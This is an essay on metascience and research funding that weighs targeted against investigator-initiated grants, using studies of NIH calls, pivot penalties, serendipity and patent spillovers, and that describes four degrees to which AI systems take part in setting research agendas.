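# Should AI systems set research agendas, and what is lost when research funding is targeted?

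## How research agendas are set and where AI enters

A research agenda is the set of questions that a field, a funder or a laboratory chooses to work on, and the share of money, people and computing time that each question gets. Most agendas result from many separate decisions by ministries, funding agencies, review panels, laboratory heads and individual researchers, and few are set out in a single document. Metascience, the empirical study of how people fund, organize and do science, covers these decisions. AI systems now contribute to some of them.

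Ministers announced one such decision on 20 February 2026, in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had picked the first 60 projects for its Alignment Project, which funds alignment research, or work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The fund stood at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, which develops such systems.

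UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. Those applicants worked with AISI's team on their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then reviewed the full proposals in depth. More than half of the shortlisted applicants received grants. More than nine in ten of the rejections came at the initial assessment, before the in-depth review.

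### Where the choices fall

UK AISI chose the topic of the call, which narrowed the field before anyone applied. Its *Our priority research areas* sets two challenges, which are how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. It lists specific questions for each discipline and also invites proposals that address the two challenges in other ways. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* states that AISI deliberately picked areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates.

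Funders next screen the proposals, then rank them and fund those at the top until the money runs out. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of research for roughly 75 years, panels of scientists score proposals for scientific merit, and advisory councils make the final decision. In practice, the scores can decide nearly everything. *Taking Stock*, by the economist Sampat, cites a 1976 congressional investigation which found that NIH institutes followed the panels' scores so strictly that the agency had little room to direct research.

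None of these steps can select a question that nobody proposed, so they all depend on what researchers choose to work on. That choice leaves the least trace, because the ideas a researcher drops never reach a funder.

The last decision is which results to follow up. One night Thomas Edison heated a filament in a vacuum, saw what physicists now call the Edison effect, wrote it in a notebook and went back to electric lighting. The political scientist Donald Stokes told this story at a conference transcribed in Columbia University's *Science The Endless Frontier 1945-1995* (1994), and said Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had stopped to think about the effect. Funders and scientists disagree about who should make this choice. In the 1960s Congressman Lawrence Fountain objected that NIH grantees could change an approved project however they liked, and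 argued that changes should require the agency's approval.

### Targeted and investigator-initiated funding

In targeted funding, a funder offers money for work on a topic or goal it has named in advance. In investigator-initiated funding, it awards money for questions researchers propose.

American medical research has used both targeted and investigator-led funding. During the Second World War, a government Committee on Medical Research set priorities with the military and paid for work on specific problems, including malaria treatments, blood substitutes and the mass production of penicillin. After the war, the NIH took over 46 of the committee's contracts and built a grants programme in which scientists proposed the questions. Targeting later returned. Sampat recounts that groups campaigning on particular diseases pressed Congress for earmarks and for "requests for applications" on their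 topics, because they saw no other way to bring health needs into a review process run by scientists. Much funding falls between the two types. AISI, for example, chose the topic of its call and let applicants propose questions within it.

Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the new NIH programme, defended the change in 1946 on practical grounds as well as on principle. He wrote that war research had often skipped promising side tracks, and that in ordinary science "the bypaths quite often lead to more important findings" than the main road. This is the argument for serendipity, a valuable finding that the research was not designed to produce. Serendipity differs from a spillover, a result that proves useful outside the area the grant was for, because a spillover can come from a planned result and a serendipitous finding can still fall within the grant's area.

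A funder that supports many projects also has a research portfolio, meaning all of those projects judged as a set. A panel that scores each proposal on its own merits could in principle approve many versions of the same good idea, and no single score would reveal the duplication. In another grant competition, more than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82 and an expert panel assessed those, but UK AISI itself chose the final 20. A final step like this at least gives the funder a chance to balance the portfolio.

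Balancing research funding means dividing money between exploration (trying uncertain options to learn about them) and exploitation (using the option that looks best now). In the Alignment Project's call, the preference for underrated areas favours exploration, while the feasibility criterion probably favours exploitation.

### Who picks the question, and whether a use is in view

Debates about science policy often contrast "mission-directed" research with "curiosity-driven" research. These labels conflate who picks the question with whether anyone has a practical use in mind.

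The budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a national public funder, shows how easily this happens. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* puts about £14.5 billion over the four years to 2030 under "curiosity-driven research", against £8.3 billion for strategic government and societal priorities and £7.4 billion for supporting innovative companies. "Curiosity-driven" describes a motive, but UKRI's *2026 budget allocations* explains that the heading includes competitive, applicant-led research and block grants to English universities with no purpose attached, so what belongs under it depends on who chooses the research. An engineer who applies, unprompted, for money to make a cheaper battery could be funded under this heading even if curiosity isn't the motive.

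Stokes traced the confusion about the role of practical use in research to a 1945 aphorism, that basic research is done without thought of practical ends, which people came to read as a definition. It encouraged a picture of research as a single line with "basic" at one end and "applied" at the other. Louis Pasteur would belong at both ends, because he wanted to understand microbes at the most fundamental level and also to deal with anthrax in sheep, spoilage in wine and rabies in people.

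Stokes therefore replaced the line with two axes, one for the quest for fundamental understanding and one for considerations of use. Niels Bohr's work on the structure of the atom scores high only on understanding, Edison's work only on use, and Pasteur's on both. Stokes named the region where both are high "Pasteur's quadrant" and argued that every basic science owes its modern form partly to such work.

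Neither axis covers who picked the question, and this can vary independently of both. A government can decide to build up high-energy physics with no application in view, and a scientist can choose to work on a disease without prompting. Evidence that targeting does harm is therefore not evidence against useful research, and the many successes of useful research do not show that funders should pick the questions.

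### Bush, Polanyi and Weinberg

The aphorism came from Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American war research. In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his report to the president, Bush (1945) described basic research as "scientific capital" from which new products and industries come. He argued that industry and government mostly apply existing knowledge, so the state should pay universities and research institutes to produce more. He wanted a new agency that would preserve freedom of inquiry, leave the method and scope of research to the institutions doing it, and answer to the president and Congress. His main rival, Senator Harley Kilgore, sought more planning from above and more direct political accountability.

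Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, went much further. He wrote of central direction that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compares scientists to helpers assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each helper takes a share of the pieces away to work alone, few of the pieces will fit together. They do best working in sight of one another, each watching for the step that the latest piece has made possible. A single director would limit the group to what one person can see. Polanyi argues that scientists coordinate in the same way, by adjusting to each other's published results, much as buyers and sellers adjust to prices.

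That is a very strong claim, supported mostly by anecdote. In January 1945, a few months before the atomic bomb, Polanyi and Bertrand Russell were asked on the BBC about technical uses of relativity and could not think of one. Around the same time, the Royal Society tried to list neglected subjects that deserved more support, and Polanyi, who helped compile the list for chemistry, found the result vague and trivial. Two failures of foresight do not show that it must always fail. Polanyi also expressly set aside the large amount of research in industrial and government laboratories, where directors choose the problems. He admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work, but thought the risk worth taking.

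Polanyi trusted scientists to settle even the division of money between fields, because each can judge the work next to their own, and chains of these overlapping judgments connect astronomy to medicine. Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, trusted experts less on this question. Weinberg (1963) observed in *Criteria for Scientific Choice* that specialist panels nearly always recommend more money for their own specialty, because "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same." A panel can judge how well a group will do a piece of research, but it can't determine from inside the field why society should want it.

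Weinberg separated internal criteria from external ones. The internal criteria are whether a field is ready for exploitation and whether its people are competent. The external criteria, which he thought more important, are technological merit, social merit and scientific merit. He defined scientific merit by how much a field illuminates its neighbours. He proposed seating people from neighbouring fields on every panel, which is somewhat like Polanyi's overlapping judgments.

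Polanyi and Weinberg disagreed more deeply about whether the practical benefits of science can be predicted. Polanyi called them "doubly unpredictable". Weinberg thought that technological windfalls from unrelated research were the exception, and that most basic research in support of a technology could be tied at least crudely to its goal. Both made an empirical claim about how often useful results come from unexpected places, but neither supported it with a count.

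### Four degrees of AI involvement

Bush, Polanyi and Weinberg disagreed about which people should set research agendas. AI systems can now do part of this work, and how much they do varies widely.

| Degree | What the AI system does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advises a researcher | The area, the question and the funding |
| 2 | Screens or scores proposals | The topic of the call and the questions that applicants propose |
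| 3 | Picks the specific question | The area |
| 4 | Sets the area itself | At most, whether to supply the resources |

The first three degrees exist in 2026. Google's AI co-scientist is an example of degree 1. Scientists set a research goal, and the system generates and ranks hypotheses for them.

At degree 2, funders have an obvious motive to use AI, since they may receive from five to more than a hundred proposals for each award. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes one organization learning to use AI in its grantmaking decisions. *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), draws on work with 13 funders across three continents, some still exploring such tools and others already using them.

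*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) is an example of degree 3. Fujimura gave a coding agent a one- or two-sentence description of an area, societal problems that it could study with open data. The agent had to write at least twelve candidate questions, score them, get one critique from a different model and choose a question, with no human selection. It then carried out the study and wrote the paper. Automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and revise alignment experiments with little human direction, can also work at this degree.

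Whoever describes the research area in an agent's instructions keeps a lot of influence over what it studies. During development, Fujimura's instructions for one run named computer science as the field. That run produced no candidates about societal problems and ended in a study of caching. The next run used the same model but replaced the field with a hint about societal problems. Of its 15 candidates, 14 concerned such problems, and the agent chose to study the monitoring of drinking water. Other instructions also changed between the two runs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

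An AI system that drafts an agenda for people to accept or reject is still giving advice, which falls short of degree 4. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, welcome such drafts but insist that people keep real authority to reject them. Fujimura came closest to degree 4 in the first development run, which had no set area and no procedure for selecting a question. The agent listed two candidates, picked an exact calculation for a classical probability problem, and finished in about 12 minutes of the three hours available. This was a single run of an early version, and a more elaborate system might choose quite differently.

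## What targeted funding does to the direction of science

Whoever sets an agenda, whether a minister or an AI system, can offer resources for work on a topic, but researchers decide whether to switch to it. The NIH usually targets topics through requests for applications (RFAs), which are one-time competitions on a stated topic with money set aside for it. RFAs run alongside the open competitions for investigator-initiated grants. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used RFAs to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on.

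NIH staff told Myers that they write RFAs partly in response to politics and partly to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. Congress regularly asks for research on particular topics in its spending bills, but staff rarely turn such a request into a call on that topic alone. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for example, they included a Zika vaccine in a much wider call for countermeasures against pathogens. Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said another purpose was to support risky science that might do badly when panels review unsolicited proposals.

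Scientists therefore probably like RFA topics less than the average topic. If the NIH offers more money for unappealing topics, the results will understate how much money influences scientists' choice of topics and overstate how much it costs to change their direction.

### Who answers a call

To measure distance, Myers used the algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine built to find related articles in PubMed, its database of biomedical papers. The similarity of two documents *a* and *b* is

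$$\mathrm{Sim}(a,b)=\sum_{j} w_{j,a}\,w_{j,b}$$

where $w_{j,a}$ is the weight of topic $j$ in document $a$. The weight rises with how often the topic occurs in the document and falls with how common it is across the literature. Two papers that both keep returning to a rare virus score high, and two papers that both mention cells don't. Myers scored each RFA in this way against each scientist's earlier publications.

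The data pair roughly 140,000 potential applicants with the calls they could have entered, about 20 million pairs in all. A scientist applied in about one pair in 1,800. Most of those who applied already worked on something close to the call's topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the results, being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money offered also mattered, but much less.

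A funder that names a topic, then, first attracts researchers who were already working on related topics. Some may have planned the same work and would otherwise have submitted it to an open competition.

### The price of a change of direction

A raw comparison of large and small calls would understate the pull of money, because scientists expect a large purse to attract rivals and may stay away for that reason. Myers first predicted how many competitors each scientist would expect, and then estimated

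$$\Pr(\mathrm{entry}_{ij})=\alpha+\sigma S_{ij}+\phi P_j+\delta\tilde n_{ij}+\epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between scientist $i$'s past work and call $j$, $P_j$ is the money in the call, and $\tilde n_{ij}$ is the expected number of competitors. In one version of the model, allowing for competitors raised the estimated effect of money on the chance of applying by about 70%. Even then, a one-standard-deviation change in similarity changed that chance about four times as much as a one-standard-deviation change in money.

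Comparing $\phi$ with $\sigma$ shows how much extra funding makes up for a given distance. *The Economics of Science* (Myers, 2023), a set of lecture slides, puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding makes up for a loss of about 1% in similarity. A scientist values one standard deviation of similarity about as much as a fourfold increase in expected grant funding. The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million per year.

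One standard deviation is a short distance. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in the same species would be closer to that work than most scientists' next projects are to their last, and a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about average. It would take roughly the fourfold increase to make the DNA vaccine project as attractive as the dengue trial, though most outsiders would say that a virologist who chose it had stayed in the same field.

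The size of NIH awards gives a second way to gauge how hard it is for scientists to change topic. If it were easy, they would apply to any call with better odds or larger awards until the advantage disappeared. Myers found that RFA awards were about 8% larger than open awards in the same research area and period, and 12% to 22% larger among awards to the same scientist. According to the slides, RFA applicants were also more likely to win. That result may depend on the controls, because the raw success rate was slightly lower for RFAs (47%, against 50% for open applications) among the roughly 34,000 applications used in the productivity estimates. Whatever advantage remains in effect compensates scientists for changing topic, but the funder gives it to every winner, including those who already worked close to the topic and needed no extra incentive.

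The number of capable people already working near a topic therefore matters a great deal to a funder. A call in a crowded area can be cheap. In a sparse area, the funder must pay researchers more to move from distant topics, widen the call, or settle for few applicants. UK AISI faces this problem when it asks people in several disciplines to work on alignment, though Myers's exchange rate may not apply there. Biomedical scientists often depend on single pieces of equipment that cost more than $100,000, while a mathematician who changes topic leaves no such equipment behind. But training and taste also make researchers harder to move, and that applies to mathematicians too.

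Redirecting scientists can still be worth the high cost. Myers found that RFA grants led to at least as many publications as open grants, and suggested that the scientists who pursue RFAs are more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost. With full controls, winning either type of grant raised the average impact factor of the journals a scientist published in by about 7%. These measures of output are weak evidence of whether the NIH got the knowledge it wanted. If the RFAs drew productive scientists away from open competitions, losses elsewhere offset part of the gain.

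Evidence from France is less favourable to targeting. Carayol and Lanoë studied a funder there that ran both open and thematic calls. They found that research from the open calls drew more citations, but scientists with thematic grants broadened their circle of co-authors more (reported in Mancuso and Broström, 2023, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*).

### Applicants move even when they lose

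Mancuso and Broström then studied how applicants' research changes after a call closes. They compared the text of 21 targeted calls, run by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018, with the research published by three groups: winners, unsuccessful applicants, and similar scientists in the same fields who had not applied. Applicants' research moved towards the topic of the call more than non-applicants' research did. Winners' research moved no more than that of unsuccessful applicants, and differences in productivity did not explain this.

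This result is surprising because the usual reason for targeting money is that the people who get it will do the work. Mancuso and Broström had also expected what they call an application effect, in which scientists gain ideas and contacts from writing a proposal and keep them even if it is rejected. Some rejected applicants find money elsewhere for the same project or do a smaller version of it. If this is right, a call for proposals redirects far more people than it funds, and much of its influence comes from the announcement.

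The data also fit a simpler explanation, that the applicants were already heading towards the topic before the call appeared. Matching them to non-applicants with similar past work can't rule this out, because the two groups may have had different plans. In that case, the call drew on an existing trend rather than creating one. The awards weren't necessarily wasted, since unsuccessful applicants may have carried out their projects with another funder's money.

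It is unclear how long redirection lasts. Mancuso and Broström read Myers as showing that grantees' articles start close to the topic of the RFA and become less similar to it after a few years. In slides, Myers answers "yes" to the question of whether redirections persist. Both could be true if the effect weakens without disappearing, but a funder that hopes to build a lasting field would need to know how much of the effect remains.

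### The pivot penalty

One drawback of targeted funding is that researchers must be persuaded to change topics. Another is that their work may be worse, or at least less influential, once they have. Hill and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, using about 26 million papers and 1.7 million patents. For papers, they measured how far a researcher had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new article with those cited in the researcher's recent articles. A score of 0 means the same mix of journals, and 1 means no overlap.

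Impact fell steeply as the size of the pivot increased. About 7% of papers with the smallest pivots reached the top 5% for citations in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those with the largest. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and has grown over five decades.

Researchers who pivot may differ from those who stay. Some leave a topic because they have run out of ideas, and their next paper might have done badly on any topic. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at outside events that pushed or pulled people into new areas, including the COVID-19 pandemic, and found the penalty there too. This makes it much less likely that selection alone explains the penalty. Citations are still an imperfect measure of what a funder wants from a pivot. A competent COVID study by a newcomer could have been useful to a hospital in 2020 but attracted few citations.

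Part of the penalty presumably arises because established scientists leave behind expertise, contacts and a reputation. This can't be the whole explanation, because *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to doctoral programmes who want to change discipline already face a penalty at admission, before they have much to lose. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate, and no more likely to reach exceptional publication or citation impact. The paper also provides suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the target discipline removes about three quarters of the admissions penalty. A funder that wants newcomers in a field might therefore benefit from pairing them with people already in it, although the study didn't test this for grants.

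The pivot penalty probably doesn't conflict with Myers's finding that RFA grants were at least as productive as open ones, because the RFAs mostly attracted scientists who were close to the topic, and the typical winner made a small pivot. Together, the two results suggest that targeting works tolerably well when scientists move to a nearby topic. They give much less support to the hope that a large enough budget will turn experts in one subject into leaders in a remote one.

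### The Howard Hughes comparison

Funders also influence research through the terms of a grant. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied those terms, and readers can easily mistake its result for evidence about targeting.

One study followed 73 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American research funder, appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI funds scientists and lets them choose their projects. Appointments last five years, the first renewal review is fairly lenient, and investigators who fail a review receive temporary funding while they wind down their work. A standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lasts three to five years, pays for a project the applicant described in advance, and is hard to renew without results.

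Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and were funded mainly by NIH grants. They weighted the comparison group so that its members' records resembled those of the HHMI investigators before appointment, then compared how each group's output changed. HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% for citations.

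HHMI investigators also failed more often. They produced 35% more papers that drew fewer citations, adjusted for age, than their own least-cited work from before the appointment. They also moved into topics that were new to them. One would expect both more hits and more flops from scientists taking larger risks, so the increase in flops makes the increase in hits more believable.

The weighting can only use what appears in a scientist's record. HHMI's selectors considered colleagues' opinions as well as publication lists, and may have spotted people who were about to do their best work. An appointment also brings prestige and often more money, and the prestige could attract more citations to papers of the same quality.

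Both groups largely chose their own questions, since the NIH grants in the comparison were mostly investigator-initiated. The groups differed in the length of their support, the tolerance of failure, whether the funding focused on a person or a project, and their resources. The study therefore supports long, forgiving funding of very good scientists, but it does not isolate the effect of letting them choose their questions. Such funding might also work if the funder named a topic and then gave scientists seven years and permission to fail.

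### Where direction from above has worked

The American wartime medical programme set targets and met several of them. Ginexi notes in *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?* that the programme funded research through contracts, which gave the government control over the direction and goals of the work. Sampat writes that it supported some fundamental research, but also clinical trials, manufacturing and the spread of new treatments, and that it managed the flow of knowledge between the groups involved.

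Azoulay and Li (2022) argue in *Scientific Grant Funding* that contracts suit research when the funder can specify in advance what it wants and there is little worry about how the inventor will earn a return, as when the military is the one large customer. Grants are better suited to problems that nobody can define beforehand and whose solutions will benefit many people besides the funder.

The wartime problems fitted the first description closely. Alexander Fleming had noticed penicillin's effect by accident in 1928, and by 1941 doctors in Oxford had tried it on patients. The remaining problem was making enough of it. The Allies had also lost access to most of the world's quinine and needed a substitute that would keep malaria from disabling soldiers. Blood substitutes had to survive storage and transport and keep the wounded alive. In each case, an official with no special talent for science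 could describe what would count as success, and the army would use whatever worked.

Other conditions helped and would be hard to repeat. Patriotism and a shortage of alternatives probably made scientists much cheaper to redirect than Myers's virologist, though many resented the political control. The programme could also draw on earlier discoveries. Bush stressed that many of the major wartime advances relied on prewar basic research, and penicillin is an example. A directed programme can do very well for a few years by using up a stock of earlier discoveries, so its success in that period is weak evidence about how to produce more of them.

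A second justification for targeting is that people would otherwise neglect some important problems. Azoulay and Li again use malaria as an example. Treatments would have enormous social value, but neither patients nor their governments can afford them, so firms work on the problems of wealthier customers. Patents don't help, because they reward firms for making what paying customers already want.

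This is an argument about companies, and it is less clear that academic scientists neglect disease in the same way. Myers cites Bhattacharya and Packalen, who found that biomedical scientists as a whole do move towards more common diseases and towards fields with growing scientific opportunities. But Insel listed opening up relatively neglected fields among the reasons for RFAs, and he was in a position to see what the open competitions had failed to bring in.

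A 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which Myers sets out in the same slides, suggests why scientists might neglect an area even when they expect it to matter. There are two technologies, and only the first has buyers today. With probability $p$, demand will switch to the second. With probability $v$, another scientist will make the next improvement. Each improvement multiplies quality by $1+\lambda$. A scientist who improves the second technology now gets nothing at first, and can later expect

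$$(1-v)\,p\,(1+\lambda)$$

because the payoff arrives only if demand switches and nobody has overtaken the work. Society also benefits when someone does overtake it, since the newcomer builds on the earlier advance. That adds $v\,p\,(1+\lambda)^2$, which the first scientist never receives. Scientists therefore spend too little time on the second technology, and the shortfall grows as competition gets stronger.

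A funder could correct this by paying for work on the second technology, if it can tell which neglected technology is worth having. The economist Samuel Kortum objected that in the model rivals are only a threat, whereas scientists also learn from others working in their area. The difficulty of switching fields can also help, because researchers who are stuck in an unfashionable field keep it alive, which is valuable if demand later turns their way. A funder that made switching easy for everyone could end up with too many researchers in the same field.

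### Projects that leave no record

Judging a targeted programme means comparing what it produced with what the same money and people would have produced without it. None of these studies measures the latter. For instance, nobody can rerun the war without the medical programme to see how many years later penicillin would have reached ordinary patients.

The grant studies do better by comparing funded scientists with unsuccessful applicants or non-applicants, but they cannot track many projects. When an RFA application fails, the applicant can revise it and submit it to an open competition. The NIH's data do not link the two applications, so Myers could not readily trace a rejected idea to its next attempt. Studies that track movement through publications capture only the moves that led to a paper. Counting papers on the named topic would also miss results that proved useful elsewhere.

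Displacement is even harder to measure. Unless the budget grows, money for an RFA comes from other research, perhaps the last few proposals that an open competition would have funded. Comparisons between RFA winners and losers leave out the scientists who wrote those proposals. Myers assumes that each scientist is too small to affect the others, which is reasonable for one person's decision to apply. But that assumption can't be used to predict what would happen if a funder moved half its budget into targeted calls, and Myers limits the conclusions to the scale on which the NIH used RFAs at the time.

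Azoulay and Li recommend that funders compare the scientists, institutions or fields they support with those they don't, and use randomized experiments where they can. If funders chose winners by lottery from among good applicants, they could tell whether the winners did better because of the funding or because they were better to begin with. They still would not see the proposals that scientists never wrote because they knew the funder wanted something else.

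Randomizing the topics would come closer to measuring how targeted funding changes the direction of science. A funder could draft twice as many calls for proposals as it can afford, issue half of them at random, and follow both sets of fields for a decade. Comparing the two sets would show how much new work a call creates and how much it takes from neighbouring subjects, though only in what scientists published.

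## How often research pays off outside its target

A project can miss its target and still produce something useful elsewhere. Opponents of targeted funding have long argued that this happens often, and they usually illustrate it with famous accidents. Louis Daguerre spent years trying to produce photographic images on silver plates. After another failure he left the plates in a chemical cabinet overnight, and fumes from a spilled jar of mercury produced a perfect picture. Charles Richet was looking for the threshold doses of poisons when he discovered anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, and he won a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

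Stories of accidental discovery can't show how often accidents pay off, because people only retell the ones that did and nobody keeps a record of the rest. Projects that found exactly what they were looking for also make less interesting stories, so planned successes rarely enter the comparison.

Some of the stories may not be true. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, drew on the archive of Robert K. Merton, the sociologist who brought the term into social science. Merton collected these anecdotes for decades and wrote reminders in the margins to check them, but he could seldom satisfy himself that they were authentic. Yaqub points out that written records can lead readers to understate or overstate serendipity. Scientists leave accidents out of their papers, sometimes for fear that a discovery will look like luck. But a grant proposal contains what the applicant thought would win the money,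 so a result the applicant expected can look like a surprise.

### Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s two American agencies tried to replace anecdotes with counts. For the Defense Department's Project Hindsight, teams of specialists compared 20 recent weapon systems and other major pieces of military equipment with their predecessors. They traced the new technology in each back to 710 "events", meaning novel ideas and the work that tested them. The defence sector had funded about 95% of these events, and only 0.3% came from undirected science.

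This result was striking because of how research spending was divided. Between 1946 and 1963, the Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and the rest of the government spent $6 billion, according to a 2019 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. If all research had been equally likely to help with weapons, roughly 40% of the events should have come from outside the department.

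The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, responded by commissioning a study called TRACES. Its investigators also started from finished innovations, but followed each one back as far as they could. They traced magnetic ferrites, for example, from chemistry done in 1895 through telecommunications, ceramics and magnetic theory to the computers of the early 1950s. About 70% of the events in TRACES were "non-mission" research, which scientists had done without the eventual application in mind.

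Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each team looked. Hindsight looked back only 20 years. In TRACES, 75% to 80% of the non-mission research had already been done 15 to 20 years before the innovation appeared. A 20-year limit would have excluded the ferrites research done before the early 1930s, which spanned more than three decades. Hindsight also compared new equipment with old, which excluded any science that both generations of a weapon relied on. For example, it could not count Maxwell's equations as new in any radar set, because every radar set relies on them.

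The time limit probably isn't the whole explanation. If it had excluded a lot of older research, one might expect events to become more common towards the 20-year limit, but they became much rarer, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. The comparison with older equipment could also explain some of that decline. The two teams also classified research differently, and Hindsight gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a minor improvement to a component.

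Each agency got an answer that suited it. Both studies also started with successes and traced them back to earlier research, so neither could measure how much research of either kind had led nowhere.

### Four types of serendipity

Counting surprises also requires defining them. Yaqub compared hundreds of reported cases and sorted them into four types, based on whether the researchers were working on a defined problem and what kind of problem the discovery solved. The types are named after Horace Walpole, who coined the word "serendipity" in 1754, and after Merton, Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan.

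| Type | What the researchers were looking for | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | An answer to a defined problem | A different problem | Pfizer was developing Viagra for angina when clinical trials showed that it treats erectile dysfunction |
| Mertonian | An answer to a defined problem | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear had tried for a decade to make rubber withstand heat when he accidentally let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
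| Bushian | Nothing in particular | A problem that already existed | Constantin Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, which led to saccharin |
| Stephanian | Nothing in particular | A problem that came up later | Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask that broke without scattering, and later used the idea to make safety glass for cars |

Goodyear's accident happened because he was working on a specific problem, and it solved that problem, so it is a poor argument against targeting. Yaqub concludes that serendipity does not necessarily weaken the case for targeted research, and that how it is distributed across the four types may matter more than how common it is overall.

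The types are hard to apply in practice. A sugar import company paid for Fahlberg's research, so the work was perhaps less open-ended than it sounds. The choice of time window also matters. Roy Plunkett discovered Teflon while looking for a non-toxic refrigerant. It was too expensive to be useful at first, so an observer a year later would have recorded it as a curiosity. The builders of the atomic bomb then used it for gaskets that had to resist a corrosive gas, and it reached cookware decades later.

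The large statistical studies look for results in a different area from the grant. This method can detect a case like Viagra, but it misses Goodyear's because his result stayed on target. It detects a case like Benedictus's only if the data cover enough years.

### From grants to patents

An earlier study found that over 40% of the drugs approved in the United States between 1988 and 2005 had patents that cited an NIH-funded publication. Like Hindsight, it started from successes. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, started from grants, including those that led to nothing. They took 153,076 NIH grants from 1980 to 2005, found the papers that acknowledged each grant, and then found the patents that cited those papers. They counted patents for any disease, however long after the grant, up to 2012.

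The NIH may give more money to areas that are about to flourish anyway, so a simple correlation between grants and patents would be weak evidence that the grants led to the patents. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by using the agency's funding rules. Most NIH institutes cover a disease or a body system, and each institute funds applications in order of rank until its budget runs out. Close to the cut-off, it is more or less luck which applications get funded.

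The study gives the example of two areas of cancer research that each have five applications near the funding cut-off, at $2 million apiece. Each area would expect about $5 million. If one gets three awards and the other gets two, the first receives $1 million more than expected and the second $1 million less. The study used such windfalls, from the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off, to estimate the effect of extra money.

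An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one for every two to three grants. This net figure covers all company patents that build on similar research, so public money that only replaced private money would not raise it. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.4, but a simpler method that did not rely on windfalls gave a somewhat higher and more precise estimate of 3.6.

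About half of the extra patents seem to fall outside the disease area that received the money. The windfall method gives 1.4 additional patents in the same area and 2.2 in other areas. (These figures come from separate regressions and don't add up to the overall estimate of 2.7.) That puts about 60% of the effect in other areas, which is why Azoulay and colleagues write that over half of the patents cross disease areas. The simpler method gives 2.7 in the same area and 2.3 in others, which puts slightly under half in other areas.

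A funder that counted only patents in its own area would miss around half of the extra patents its money produced. But targeting still has a large effect. The sample includes 17 institutes, so if they were all the same size and funding were no more likely to produce patents in its own area than in any other, only about 6% of the extra patents would have been in that area.

It is also unclear how many of these crossings were unexpected. The study assigns each patent to the institute that funded the most publications cited in the patent, which is a rough guide to the disease the patent concerns. Three of the institutes, including the one for general medical sciences, have no target disease. When the National Cancer Institute funds a study of cell division in frog embryos, an example from the paper, its staff presumably know that the results could also matter for tissue regeneration and ageing.

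Disease-oriented grants seem only slightly more likely than other grants to lead to a patent. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) describes a related study in which about 35% of disease-oriented grants did, compared with 30% of other grants. We can't learn much about targeted calls from either result. Azoulay and colleagues left out grants from requests for applications (RFAs) because special panels review them.

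### What counts as unexpected

*Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) included those grants and looked at publications, which are much more common than patents. At the request of Congress, the NIH has labelled its grants by disease, condition and research area since 2008. The average grant in the study had about six labels. Publications don't have these labels, so Aslan and colleagues trained an algorithm on the abstracts of labelled grants and used it to label the publications that came out of the grants.

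A category counts as unexpected if the publication has it and the grant doesn't. Suppose a grant in the categories "diabetes" and "nutrition" leads to a paper in the categories "diabetes" and "cardiovascular". The paper has one unexpected category, which is half of its total. Some NIH categories are nearly identical, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so the study also reports results after merging similar ones into 32 clusters.

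| Result | Original categories | After merging similar categories |
|---|---|---|
| Publications with at least one unexpected category | 70% | 58% |
| The same, allowing for errors by the algorithm | 66% | 55% |
| Average share of a publication's categories that were unexpected | 40% | 33% |
| Publications with no category in common with the grant | 13% | 11% |

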